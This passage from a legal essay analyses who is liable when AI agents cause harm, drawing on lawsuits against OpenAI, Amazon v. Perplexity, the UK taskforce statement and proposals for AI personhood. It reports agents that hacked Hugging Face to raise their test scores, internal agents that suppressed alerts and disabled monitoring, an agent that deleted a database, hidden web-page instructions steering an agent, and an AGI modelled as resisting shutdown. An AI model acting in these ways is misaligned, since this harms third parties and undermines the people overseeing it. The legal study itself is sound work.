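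But the RubyGems attack only came to light after July. OpenAI may not have known about it when it called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented", and if so, the earlier attack could not have alerted it to the risk. The state's best reply is that OpenAI should have noticed. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have known, and a company that runs hundreds of agents trained to hack, with the filters off, should monitor where they go. On this argument, the 80 incidents count mainly as evidence of poor monitoring.

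Bonta also relies on some of OpenAI's later disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures are relevant to whether such an incident might happen again, which a judge must consider before ordering a company to change how it works, but they cannot show what OpenAI knew in July.

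OpenAI's main public reply is that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. Anthropic, Google and Meta have said that their models made similar attacks. The complaint has some force as a matter of fairness, because Bonta has sued only one of the four over such attacks. But it is a weak legal defence, since a driver cannot escape a speeding fine because others were speeding too. It could help OpenAI in a negligence case, where courts consider what other companies in the industry do. However, it also undermines any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, unless OpenAI can show that the labs found the problem only after July.

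The state is seeking an injunction, the profits from the practices it complains about, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and a million of those would bring penalties of $2.5 billion.

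### Why hacking law may not apply

Both lawsuits are civil cases. No prosecutor has charged OpenAI with hacking, and the main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would make that difficult. It punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Suppose that somebody breaks into the pottery's computer to find out whether the garden-centre chain's pots are ready:

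| Who breaks in | Who intended it | Whom prosecutors could charge |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing clerk | The clerk | The clerk, and probably the chain |
| An AI agent, because the clerk told it to | The clerk | The clerk, and probably the chain |
| An AI agent that the clerk had only told to "check on the order" | No person | Perhaps nobody |

The chain appears in the first two rows because American law generally makes a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit. Since a company has no mind, the law treats the employee's state of mind as the company's. In the third row, there is no employee's state of mind to attribute to the company. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a crime, and courts have never found criminal intent in software.

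Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in the newsletter Transformer that if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for what the employee did. "When an AI agent does it, the law treats it very differently", he added, "at least for now". His point also applies to civil liability, because a company is vicariously liable for its employees but not for its AI agents, so the victim has to show that the company itself was at fault.

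Ryan Calo told the news agency AFP that a criminal case would probably fail. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual test in American criminal law, where a reckless person consciously ignores a serious risk and someone who is practically certain of the result is said to act knowingly. OpenAI's restart on 7 July might meet the usual test if its staff understood the risk, but it is much less likely to meet Calo's. Even the usual test may not be enough under the federal Act, because its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to people who intentionally got into the computer.

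Britain may have the same gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Britain's hacking law dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

One reason to close the gap is that a company should not be able to use an agent to obtain what it could not lawfully obtain through an employee. Another is that a civil award may not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In Tempe, prosecutors could at least charge the safety driver, Vasquez, whose job was to watch one car and step in. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had a similar job, so quite possibly no one is guilty if the company is not.

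I think the most serious objection to a crime of reckless testing is that labs that fear prosecution might test less or keep quiet about what goes wrong. Before they release a model, labs need to test whether it can hack. Much of the evidence in both lawsuits comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing labs for failing to contain a test or to report an escape, and by treating labs that report promptly more leniently.

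### What Congress might do

Two months after OpenAI's announcement, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that hack. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that AI executives describe their product as out of control and then deny responsibility for it. OpenAI has never put it so bluntly, but it has described the attack as something its models did, and it denies that LASST has any case against it.

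Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws could be hard to use because they require proof of intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote with people in mind. He thought existing civil law could help a good deal, because state tort law is flexible and the FTC can already act against unfair and deceptive practices. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

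LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply strict liability to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to let people sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. The Act already allows some victims to sue, but only over a violation of it, which brings back the problem of intent. It also expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. Ohm's strict liability proposal would not help Hugging Face, because nobody was physically hurt, but his change to the Act might help it a lot.

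The Trump administration has mostly relied on existing law and voluntary promises. The FTC, whose chairman rejects the idea that AI tools act by themselves, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs under its existing powers. The day before the hearing, several AI executives signed a White House document stating that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue anyone for breaking it.

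There is a reasonable argument that existing liability is enough, but liability only affects a company if somebody sues. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence now, without having to prove that anyone knew about the attack. Calo adds that it will be easier to show that such attacks are foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen". But Hugging Face, the direct victim, has said that it won't sue. LASST had to use an indirect route, and the state can't sue over every break-in.

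Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to write the liability into federal law through the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley said that AI agents are a product, and that whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

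Accounts of the bill also differ on criminal penalties. According to Roll Call, Hawley said the bill would make clear that these apply to AI companies or users who deploy an agent "to commit crimes". Someone who does that already has the intent that current law requires, so this would mostly confirm existing law. LaCasse describes penalties for developers whose agents are found responsible for hacking. If those applied to a developer that was reckless but did not want the hack, the bill would close the gap in the third row of the table.

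A third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so a victim would not have to prove intent. The proposals compare as follows:

| | Who could be liable | What a victim would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ohm's strict liability | Developers and deployers | Serious injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident, but no fault |
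| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers for design, users for deployment | Recklessness |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | A harmful action by the model, even if unintended |

Hawley and Murphy's bill requires proof of recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. If the chain's agent broke into the pottery's computer, the pottery would have to show that the chain knew of a serious risk and ignored it, perhaps because the agent had tried to get into another supplier's system a month earlier. If the chain had never thought about the risk, it would not be liable under the bill, although a court could still find it negligent under state law. The bill would therefore help victims most if it added to state law. If Congress let it replace state law, as some in the industry want federal AI rules to do, careless companies would be better off than they are now.

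Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the pottery would not have to prove what the chain knew, but the pottery's claim would be against the developer. That makes sense for OpenAI, which was running its own models, but less sense if the chain had given the agent a password for the pottery's system and told it to find out about the order by any means.

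## Treating software as a company's agent or employee in law

If the purchasing clerk broke into the pottery's computer while chasing an order, the pottery could sue the garden-centre chain without proving that any manager knew about it. American lawyers call this form of vicarious liability *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"). Several legal scholars want deployers to be liable for their AI agents in much the same way, even if the deployers chose and monitored the agents carefully.

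The proposal matters most when a company replaces a person with software. If the chain's delivery driver carelessly reverses into the pottery's wall, the chain must pay, even if it hired and trained the driver well. But if self-driving software makes the same mistake, the pottery must prove that the chain was careless or the van was defective. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

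### Why software is not a legal agent

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the common law that American courts often follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, who both agree that one, the legal agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under its control. The legal agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty. Software cannot agree to anything or owe anyone a duty, so the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under this classification, the purchasing agent is a tool of the company, as the van is.

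This causes little trouble in contract law. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which two companies' programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. It matters more in tort law, because people who use a tool are generally liable for the harm it does only if they were careless.

However, the missing consent and loyalty matter less than they seem, because those parts of agency law mostly protect the principal and the legal agent from each other. The pottery is an outsider, so the clerk's loyalty makes no difference to it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate whether an AI system has legal status from whose conduct its acts count as. They argue that attributing those acts to human principals achieves the practical results that supporters of AI personhood want, without making software a person.

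A more serious obstacle is that an AI agent cannot itself commit a legal wrong for which an employer could be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) rejected vicarious liability for AI systems for this reason. Anyone who wants to apply employers' liability to AI agents has to decide which company is the employer and what counts as a wrong by software.

### Who would be the employer?

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior compared several analogies for AI, including products and animals, and preferred the analogy to a legal agent. She would hold the human or company behind the AI strictly liable under *respondeat superior*. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she argued that AI had not displaced this or other traditional tort doctrines.

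In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that a company would count as an algorithm's employer if it had substantial control over the algorithm and benefited substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's harms as if a human employee had caused them. Diamantis thought some companies were already automating work partly to reduce their liability.

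Several companies control an AI agent and profit from it, which is a problem for both proposals. Courts have faced this problem with human workers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith*, decided by the House of Lords in 1946, a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships. The hire contract described the driver as the firm's employee. When he carelessly injured someone, the judges still held the harbour authority liable, because the firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane.

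The chain is in a similar position to that firm. It tells the purchasing agent what to buy, but the vendor's instructions and the developer's model largely determine how the agent does it, and either company can change its part overnight. Under the crane test, the vendor looks more like the employer than the chain does. Diamantis's test could make both of them employers, which would let the pottery sue whichever was easier to reach. Lior's supporters could reply that the chain chose to use an agent and gave it the power to cancel orders. That is a good reason to make the chain pay, but it has more to do with who created the risk than with employment.

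### What would count as a wrong?

Ayres and Balkin note that many legal rules depend on intention, which AI systems do not have in the way people do, so a company might escape those rules by using AI. They point out that courts already deal with unknown or missing intentions in people and companies. Courts treat a person who does something practically certain to injure someone as having intended the injury. In negligence cases, they disregard intention and ask what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply both techniques to AI, presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and requiring reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it.

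Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law is sometimes more lenient with people. In the United States, someone who defames a politician is liable only if they knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Under a stricter rule, people might be too afraid of lawsuits to say useful things. Software has no such fear and no freedom to protect, so they see no reason to give it the same leniency. But its developers do fear lawsuits, and they might respond by stopping a chatbot from discussing politicians at all.

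A bigger weakness is that the comparison with legal agents makes little difference in Ayres and Balkin's own worked example. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, they would treat it like a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and its designers would be liable if they were negligent in designing or training it. An employer, by contrast, is liable for a careless employee even if it hired and trained that employee well. On their approach to defamation, a careful company would pay nothing for its chatbot's mistake, so the victim would be worse off than if an employee had made it, which is the result Ayres and Balkin wanted to avoid. They do allow for strict liability where the law already applies it to humans, and *respondeat superior* is arguably such a rule, but they do not develop the point.

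A court could instead ask whether the agent's act would have been careless if an employee had done it. This test works well for the cancelled orders, because a reasonable clerk who found twelve identical orders at monthly intervals would have wondered whether they were regular deliveries, or at least phoned the pottery. It works less well for jobs that no human does, such as reading 10,000 price lists in an hour. An agent that badly misreads one of them still has a better overall record than any clerk. Courts generally judge the particular mistake, though, just as they hold a driver with an otherwise perfect record liable for running a red light.

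*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The paper treats the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then map the links between people, companies and AI systems to divide the blame. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave an innocent instruction and could not supervise the copying, while the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

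Under this approach, a court considering the cancelled orders would ask whether the vendor had tuned the agent to clear as many orders as possible, whether the agent could estimate what a cancellation would cost the supplier, and whether anything prevented it from cancelling live orders. The pottery's lawyer could ask all of this in an ordinary negligence case, but a checklist might help a judge who has never seen an AI agent's logs. The proxy for intent is the least reliable part, because an agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted. Better evidence of fault also would not help a victim when every company involved had taken care.

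### Can a company supervise something so fast?

The law holds employers liable for what their employees do partly because employers can influence their behaviour by choosing, training, paying, supervising and dismissing them. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt doubts that such methods will work on AI agents. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a manager needs to read about one, its reasons may be impossible to inspect, and it has no wages to lose. Kolt thinks agency law is good at identifying the problems, such as a legal agent that knows more than its principal or has too much discretion, but that its usual remedies assume the agent is human. He calls for new technical and legal systems to make AI agents' activities visible and to assign liability for them.

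The best answer to Kolt is that employers have long been liable for people they could not watch. A nineteenth-century shipowner could not supervise a captain in the mid-Atlantic but still had to pay if the captain carelessly hit another ship. Kolt's doubts are a strong reason not to rely on agency law to keep an AI agent loyal to its user, but a much weaker objection to the pottery's claim, which does not depend on whether the chain could have followed the agent's every step. The chain could also slow the agent down or reduce its access, though how strongly liability would encourage this depends on the rule.

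### When the agent goes rogue

An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the "scope of employment". In *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834, a servant driving his master's cart had apparently gone out of his way to see a friend when the cart knocked a man down. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had merely taken a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". The Restatement similarly excludes from the scope of employment an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

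The limit can protect an employer even when the job gave the employee the means to do harm. An internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which he had because of his work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company rather than its business.

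If courts applied this limit to software, companies that deploy agents could argue in their defence that the agent "went rogue", but without it they would face something close to strict liability.

Take an agent that the garden-centre chain uses to check delivery dates on the pottery's website. The agent finds a security flaw, gets into the computer that runs the kiln and stops a firing, which ruins $90,000 worth of pots. The chain had tested the agent and restricted its access sensibly, so the pottery cannot win in negligence. The result under an employer's rule depends on the limit:

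| Why the agent stopped the firing | What the chain owes if the limit applies | What it owes without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| To free the kiln for the chain's own order | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| A stranger had hidden instructions to do so on a web page the agent read | Probably nothing | $90,000 |
| Nobody can tell | Probably nothing, because the pottery has to prove scope | $90,000 |

If liability is limited to acts within the scope of the agent's work, the chain is liable when the agent was pursuing the chain's goal, however badly. Breaking the chain's rules would not normally put the agent outside that scope. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses. A driver did so anyway, and the company was still liable because he was trying to win passengers for it. A line in the agent's prompt such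 as "never enter other companies' systems" would not be a defence either.

The rogue-agent defence would therefore fail in many of the best-known incidents, because an employee who did the same things would be overzealous rather than on a frolic. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database while trying to get past a credential problem in its assigned work. OpenAI's agents apparently entered Hugging Face to improve their scores in OpenAI's own test.

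The defence would do most harm when nobody knows why the agent acted. The pottery would have to prove the purpose of a system that may have none, using logs held by the chain and the agent's unreliable account of its reasoning. Human employees can at least testify about their motives. A company would also have an incentive to keep poor records, since it would escape liability for acts that nobody could explain.

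Removing the limit solves these problems, but the chain then pays for a stranger's attack that it took reasonable care to prevent. It could still avoid liability for some mistakes, because an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongs. If the court judged the agent by the standard of a careful clerk, the chain would owe nothing for a mistake that such a clerk might have made. That exception would not cover the kiln, because a careful clerk would not break into another company's computers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents unless they also had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. They propose registering each agent under the name of a person or company responsible for it.

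Mukherjee and Chang mention an older compromise from Roman law. A master who let a slave manage a fund was liable for the slave's business dealings only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the deal himself. If the chain had given its agent a budget of $50,000, a similar cap would leave the pottery $40,000 short. The Roman rule covered commercial debts, and traders could judge roughly how much they could safely lend from the size of the fund. It suits accidents poorly, because an agent with no budget can still ruin a kiln full of pots.

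*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, an American case from 1968, offers a better compromise. A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some valves on the dry dock holding the ship, and the dock partly sank. He wasn't acting for the Coast Guard's benefit, but the court still held the government liable, reasoning that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities.

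On that approach, a court would not have to find out what the agent was trying to do. Hidden instructions on web pages are a well-known danger for AI agents, so the chain would owe the $90,000 in the second row of the table. It would probably also owe it in the third, since agents are known to pursue ordinary goals in strange ways. In a related argument about negligence, Blycha and colleagues say that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. The chain might escape liability if a saboteur at the developer had secretly trained the model to attack kilns, because that danger has little to do with buying pots.

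California's AB 316 would complicate any attempt to keep the frolic limit there, because a chain that says its agent was on a frolic comes very close to making the argument the law bans. But a plaintiff normally has to prove that an employee acted within the scope of employment, so the chain could claim it was only pointing out that the pottery hadn't proved this. No court has had to decide the question, because AI agents are not employees under current law.

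### Amazon and Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Perplexity argues that its AI agent acts for the user. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent, hacking laws that also matter in the dispute over OpenAI's agents. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms.

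On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to stop because it thought Amazon would probably win: Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. Perplexity appealed, arguing that its agent did nothing different from a person visiting the site with a browser, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

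McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central reason, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only a person can "access" a computer under the Act, and the judges concluded that the person using the tool was Amazon's customer, acting through their own computer. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

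The tool argument leads to a different party here than in the chatbot cases. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's words because it had put the chatbot on its own website, whereas Perplexity's customers send the Assistant to someone else's website. The software is a tool in both cases, but the court still has to decide whose tool it is.

The answer is not obvious from how the Assistant works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon. Perplexity's system therefore determines the clicks, although the customer chooses the product. Under the test from the crane case, Perplexity would look like the employer. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supports Amazon, similarly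 argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control and left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant in other contexts, including tort. If the Assistant ordered fifty blenders instead of one, the customer could still sue Perplexity for carelessness, subject to its terms of service. The ruling does not conflict with the decision that Workday could be its customers' legal agent, because the two courts were interpreting different statutes.

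Perplexity's success may leave its customers more exposed. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, so it might be able to act against a customer who sends an agent. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could even bring hacking claims against users. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and thinks a provider that does too much could become the responsible party. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but the company kept helping them, for example by disguising where their requests came from.

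On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Perplexity's agent may keep shopping on Amazon. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, and the judges sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can try other legal theories.

### The UK statement

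The UKJT's non-binding statement of July 2026 gives English lawyers more general guidance. Under it, companies are not vicariously liable for AI systems but are often liable in negligence, unless the system's act was of an unforeseeable kind. This exception limits a company's liability much as the scope of employment limits an employer's, but it depends on what the company could have expected rather than on what the agent was trying to do.

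The UKJT had to explain why an AI system's own decision does not break the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UKJT's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. An autonomous AI system also makes something like an independent decision, but unlike in a stabbing, there may be nobody to hold responsible unless the companies behind the system are liable.

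As a result, autonomy tends to increase a company's liability. Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. The autonomous-AI defence is based on the opposite assumption, that autonomy reduces liability. The UKJT adds that much depends on the supervision the company exercised or should have exercised, so a deployer cannot reduce its liability by leaving the agent unsupervised.

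Under the statement's approach, victims usually bear the loss themselves when nobody was careless, whereas treating the AI like an employee would pass the loss to the company that deployed it. The Law Gazette reports that the statement warns "liability gaps" may emerge because causation is hard to prove when autonomous systems make the decisions.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Whittaker notes that it also does not cover how AI systems form contracts, or the economic torts, which protect businesses against wrongs such as persuading a customer to break a contract. It therefore offers little help when two purchasing agents agree a price that no human approved, or when a supplier loses a customer because an agent talked the customer out of a contract.

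The stranger's attack on the kiln is harder to classify, because it involves both misuse by a criminal and an autonomous act by the agent. The UKJT thinks a company is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. It is much stricter about autonomous acts. The chain would therefore emphasise that the stranger wrote the instructions, while the pottery would emphasise that the agent followed instructions on a web page and then worked out for itself how to get into the kiln's computer.

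## Making the AI itself a legal person

The UKJT ruled out vicarious liability because an AI system is not a legal person, but a legislature could make it one, just as the law made companies legal persons. The pottery could then sue the purchasing agent that cancelled its orders, but winning would be worth little unless the agent had money. Much of the debate about AI personhood therefore concerns who would provide that money and what they would get in return.

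### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study ways of compensating people harmed by robots. The Parliament worried that when a robot made its own decisions, victims might be unable to identify who should pay. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists six options. Five involve insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The sixth is to create, "in the long run", a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

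This was only a request for a study, and the same resolution said that for now responsibility must lie with a human. It also defined smart robots as having at least some physical form, so the garden-centre chain's purchasing agent, which is only software, would not have qualified. The third option might have protected companies more than the sixth. It would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund, without making the robot a person.

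The sixth option caused the uproar. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against it, which 257 people had signed by June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The letter called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, 2018). It objected to each existing model of legal status. If a robot's status were modelled on a human being's, the robot might claim human rights at the expense of people's own. The company model would not fit because a company has natural persons behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot would not, according to UP Magazine's translation of the letter. The trust model would not fit either, because a trust needs a human trustee.

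The human rights objection is the weakest, since the Parliament proposed a duty to pay damages and did not mention a right to vote or marry. Gizmodo reported a better objection from critics, who feared that the status would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

In November 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It imagined a self-driving car liable for its own accidents. Somebody would have to insure the car or give it money. If the money covered everything victims could claim under existing law, making the car a legal person would be a formality. If the money fell short, victims would try to sue whoever profited from the car, and courts would have to decide when to let them.

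The European Parliament then dropped the idea. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution it adopted by 626 votes to 25, says that AI systems do not need legal personality because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

A draft law attached to the resolution would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, and required them to carry insurance. Other operators would have been liable unless they proved they had taken care. Neither group could have avoided liability by arguing that "an autonomous activity, device or process" had caused the harm. California enacted a similar ban on this defense five years later, but the EU never did. The Commission instead proposed the more modest AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

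### Companies, rivers and ships

Supporters of AI personhood usually start with companies, which own property, make contracts and pay damages without having minds. The comparison shows that a legal person doesn't need to think or feel, but not that a machine would be a suitable one. A company acts through directors and employees, who can be dismissed or charged with crimes, and company law includes rules on accounts and directors' duties to protect the people who deal with the company.

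*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that personhood can be treated as a bundle of duties and rights that a legislature can assign separately, so an AI system could face penalties without having a vote. The paper also calls for each AI person to have a fixed "address", such as an entry in a register, so that others can identify it and hold it to its duties.

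Two of their examples show how different the bundles can be. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly to protect it, because the local Māori regard the river as an ancestor. Maritime law lets claimants sue a ship, mainly so that they can get paid. Even if the ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it. Leibo and colleagues think an AI agent that causes harm and has no traceable owner needs something like the ship's status.

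The comparison with ships is helpful, but it partly counts against the case for AI personhood. Seizing a ship works because ships are valuable and hard to copy. Seizing the purchasing agent would give the pottery a copy of software that the vendor can reproduce for almost nothing. A court could seize the agent's bank account, if it had one, but courts can already freeze accounts without treating them as persons. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, the House of Lords held in 1997 that an action against a ship is in reality an action against its owners, so English law doesn't need the fiction of personhood even for ships.

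A legislature would also have to decide what counts as one AI person. Thousands of businesses may use the same model as the garden-centre chain, and an agent can start other agents to help it. Leibo and colleagues would treat the long-running agent as the person, including its history, data and tools but not the underlying model. That seems workable for an agent that keeps the same job for years, but it is much less clear how it would work for one that exists for ten minutes.

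### Agents without owners

The case for making an AI agent a legal person is strongest when nobody owns the agent, because there may be no one to sue if it causes harm. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

They consider a simpler rule, that every agent must have a named person or company responsible for it, and give two reasons why it would not be enough. Owners can die, disappear or hide, and an owner might avoid liability by saying that it neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The second reason is weak, because a legislature that can create a new kind of person can also make owners strictly liable.

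Hidden owners are a problem, as Scott Shambaugh found when an anonymous operator's agent attacked his reputation. If every agent had to be registered with money set aside to pay claims, he could have claimed that money without finding the operator. However, an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to register. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the companies providing the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered agents. This might work for models that run on a developer's own servers, but not for models that people can download and run themselves.

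A registered agent might also copy itself and obtain new credentials after a court penalises it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix" company, which its owners close to escape its debts and restart under another name. They suggest identities that cannot be transferred, a permanent record of which agent created which, and a deposit that an agent would forfeit for misconduct.

None of this matters much to the pottery, which knows whose agent cancelled its orders. It needs a defendant who can pay, and compulsory insurance could provide one without making the AI a legal person. Car insurance has done this for decades without making the car a defendant. Like an AI person with its own fund, an insurer could also spare the pottery from working out whether the developer, the vendor or the retailer was at fault. Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars takes this approach.

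### Property as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) aim instead to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use AGI to mean future systems that are at least as capable as humans and can carry out long-term plans in the world.

Under current law, an AGI would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped 40% with the developer's, the developer would want to replace it with a system whose goals overlapped 80%. The AGI would have reason to resist, since it could not achieve its goals if the developer switched it off or reprogrammed it. Legal penalties would hardly deter it, because it would already expect to be shut down.

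Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Some invented numbers show how it works. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AGI's:

| | AGI keeps the peace | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
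| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AGI keeps the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AGI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each. If the two sides can trade, and years of trade would be worth 5 to each, then peace is worth 8 to each side and a surprise attack still only 4, so neither has a reason to break the peace.

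A treaty could not achieve this, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. A right not to be switched off would not be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and the right would benefit one side only at the other's expense. Small bargains benefit both sides, and courts can enforce them. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AGIs to have the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims.

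Trade makes peace possible in this model but does not guarantee it. With the numbers above, a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace, so peace depends heavily on each side trusting the other not to attack. Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AGI that was better at everything might hire humans for some tasks, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. They acknowledge that conflict could still arise in many ways even if AIs had these rights.

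Some experts worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time and that the law resolves these conflicts by balancing the rights against each other. That is true, but balancing takes time, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds. Any right to a hearing would therefore have to let people stop the system first and hold the hearing afterwards.

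Accounts also differ on where an AI system's rights would come from. Leibo and colleagues hold that a community grants whichever rights and duties are useful. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explores another approach, in which the law would recognise rights that follow from an AI system's nature. On that view, a legislature could not give an AI system a duty to pay damages and withhold those rights merely because this was convenient.

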